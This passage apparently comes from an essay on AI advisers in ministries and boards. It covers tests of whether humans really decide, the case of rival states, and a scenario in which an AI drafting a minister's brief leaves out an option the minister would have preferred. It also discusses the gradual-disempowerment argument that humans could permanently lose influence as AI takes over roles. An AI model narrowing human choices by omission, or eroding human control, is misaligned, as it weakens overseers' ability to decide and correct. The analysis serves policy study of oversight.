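A ministry that processes benefit claims makes thousands of similar decisions, so the test could work there much as it does for a lender. A budget or a response to an invasion is more like a board's decision, and secrecy may prevent courts and journalists from examining it. A public auditor or a parliamentary committee with access to classified papers could take the place of a claimant, if the government allowed it.

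The title "minister" suggests that an AI system has authority and the label "advisory" suggests that it doesn't, but neither establishes who makes the decisions. Albania, for example, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty*.

Rival states would be the hardest case. Two governments might agree that humans must make all decisions to use force, but if one broke the agreement, the other could not sue it in a court with the power to seize its records. To prove that its generals really weigh an AI system's advice, a government would have to reveal the advice, the intelligence behind it and how quickly the generals can respond. It could also forge its logs.

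Inspectors might be able to confirm that a weapon can't fire without a human's authorisation. This would show that the human is what Baum and Laux call a gate, but that human could still approve every request. Each government would also have a reason to shorten its reviews if it feared the other could act faster. An agreement on physical safeguards, or on which systems may connect to weapons, would be easier to verify than one that depended on how officers think.

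### Options that never reach the table

An adviser can influence a decision long before anyone makes it. Ji argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for example by turning merit into a score or need into a predicted cost. By the time a human chooses, some possibilities look realistic and others are no longer considered.

Suppose an AI system reads 900 pages of evidence and drafts a four-page brief with three options for a minister. It recommends the first, and the minister picks the second after a long discussion. A log would record an override, and the minister did choose among the three options. But the system may have left out a fourth option that the minister would have preferred.

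A regulator can examine a hiring shortlist as a separate decision because the rejected applications still exist, but when AI helps prepare a minister's brief, there is no record of an option that nobody wrote down. To find such options, a second team would have to prepare the brief from the same evidence without AI. A ministry could do that for a few important decisions, but probably not for its daily work.

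Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI in reports and recommendations, how they obtained the information and how they verified it. Bell also endorses another judge's reminder that a board can control the information it receives. Directors who know that AI drafted a paper can ask what it omitted, or send the paper back. But disclosure doesn't reveal what is missing, and directors may stop noticing the notice once every paper carries the same one.

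### The argument about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that goes beyond any one decision. Economies and governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given people some influence over them. As AI takes over those roles, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. This can happen without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system, because each organisation may have a sensible reason to hand over its next task, and one that refuses may lose to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future this way.

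Critics question whether the process would go that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because widespread unemployment or political unrest might disrupt the companies and governments that develop AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that gradual disempowerment is possible but argue that delegation alone doesn't establish it. People may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Showing that a loss of influence is permanent requires explaining why all of these would fail. This is a fair demand, and evidence that people sometimes defer to AI doesn't meet it. However, their argument doesn't rule out a long period in which people have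 much less influence than they want.

The control test would not detect a shift of decisions from people to AI systems, even if regulators applied it perfectly. Where the law allows an AI system to decide on loans, a lender can comply by admitting that its system does. If every lender did so, no label would be false, and no loan officer would decide anything. Misclassification law has the same limit. A court can rule that all of a taxi company's drivers are employees, but the ruling won't stop the company from replacing them with self-driving cars.

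Small influences can also add up within one organisation. Suppose a policy passes through six people in turn, from the analyst who selects the evidence to the minister who signs. Each has an AI adviser and gives way in a quarter of disagreements, so each would pass the test with a switch fraction of 0.25. If all six would have opposed the system on some point, and any one of them can concede it for good, the human view survives with probability 0.75⁶, or about 18%. The system prevails the other 82% of the time, which would fail the test if a regulator treated the six stages as one decision. The calculation assumes that each person gives way independently and that nobody later reopens the point, as a minister might by asking to see the original evidence.

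A regulator could reduce this problem by testing whole processes and publish the share of decisions in each sector that people still make. Those figures would show any decline in human influence, but a rule against false labels would give the regulator no power to stop it. To prevent that decline, legislators would have to reserve certain decisions for people or require organisations to remain able to work without their AI systems. The second requirement needs a different test, such as switching a system off for a week to see whether the staff can still do the work.
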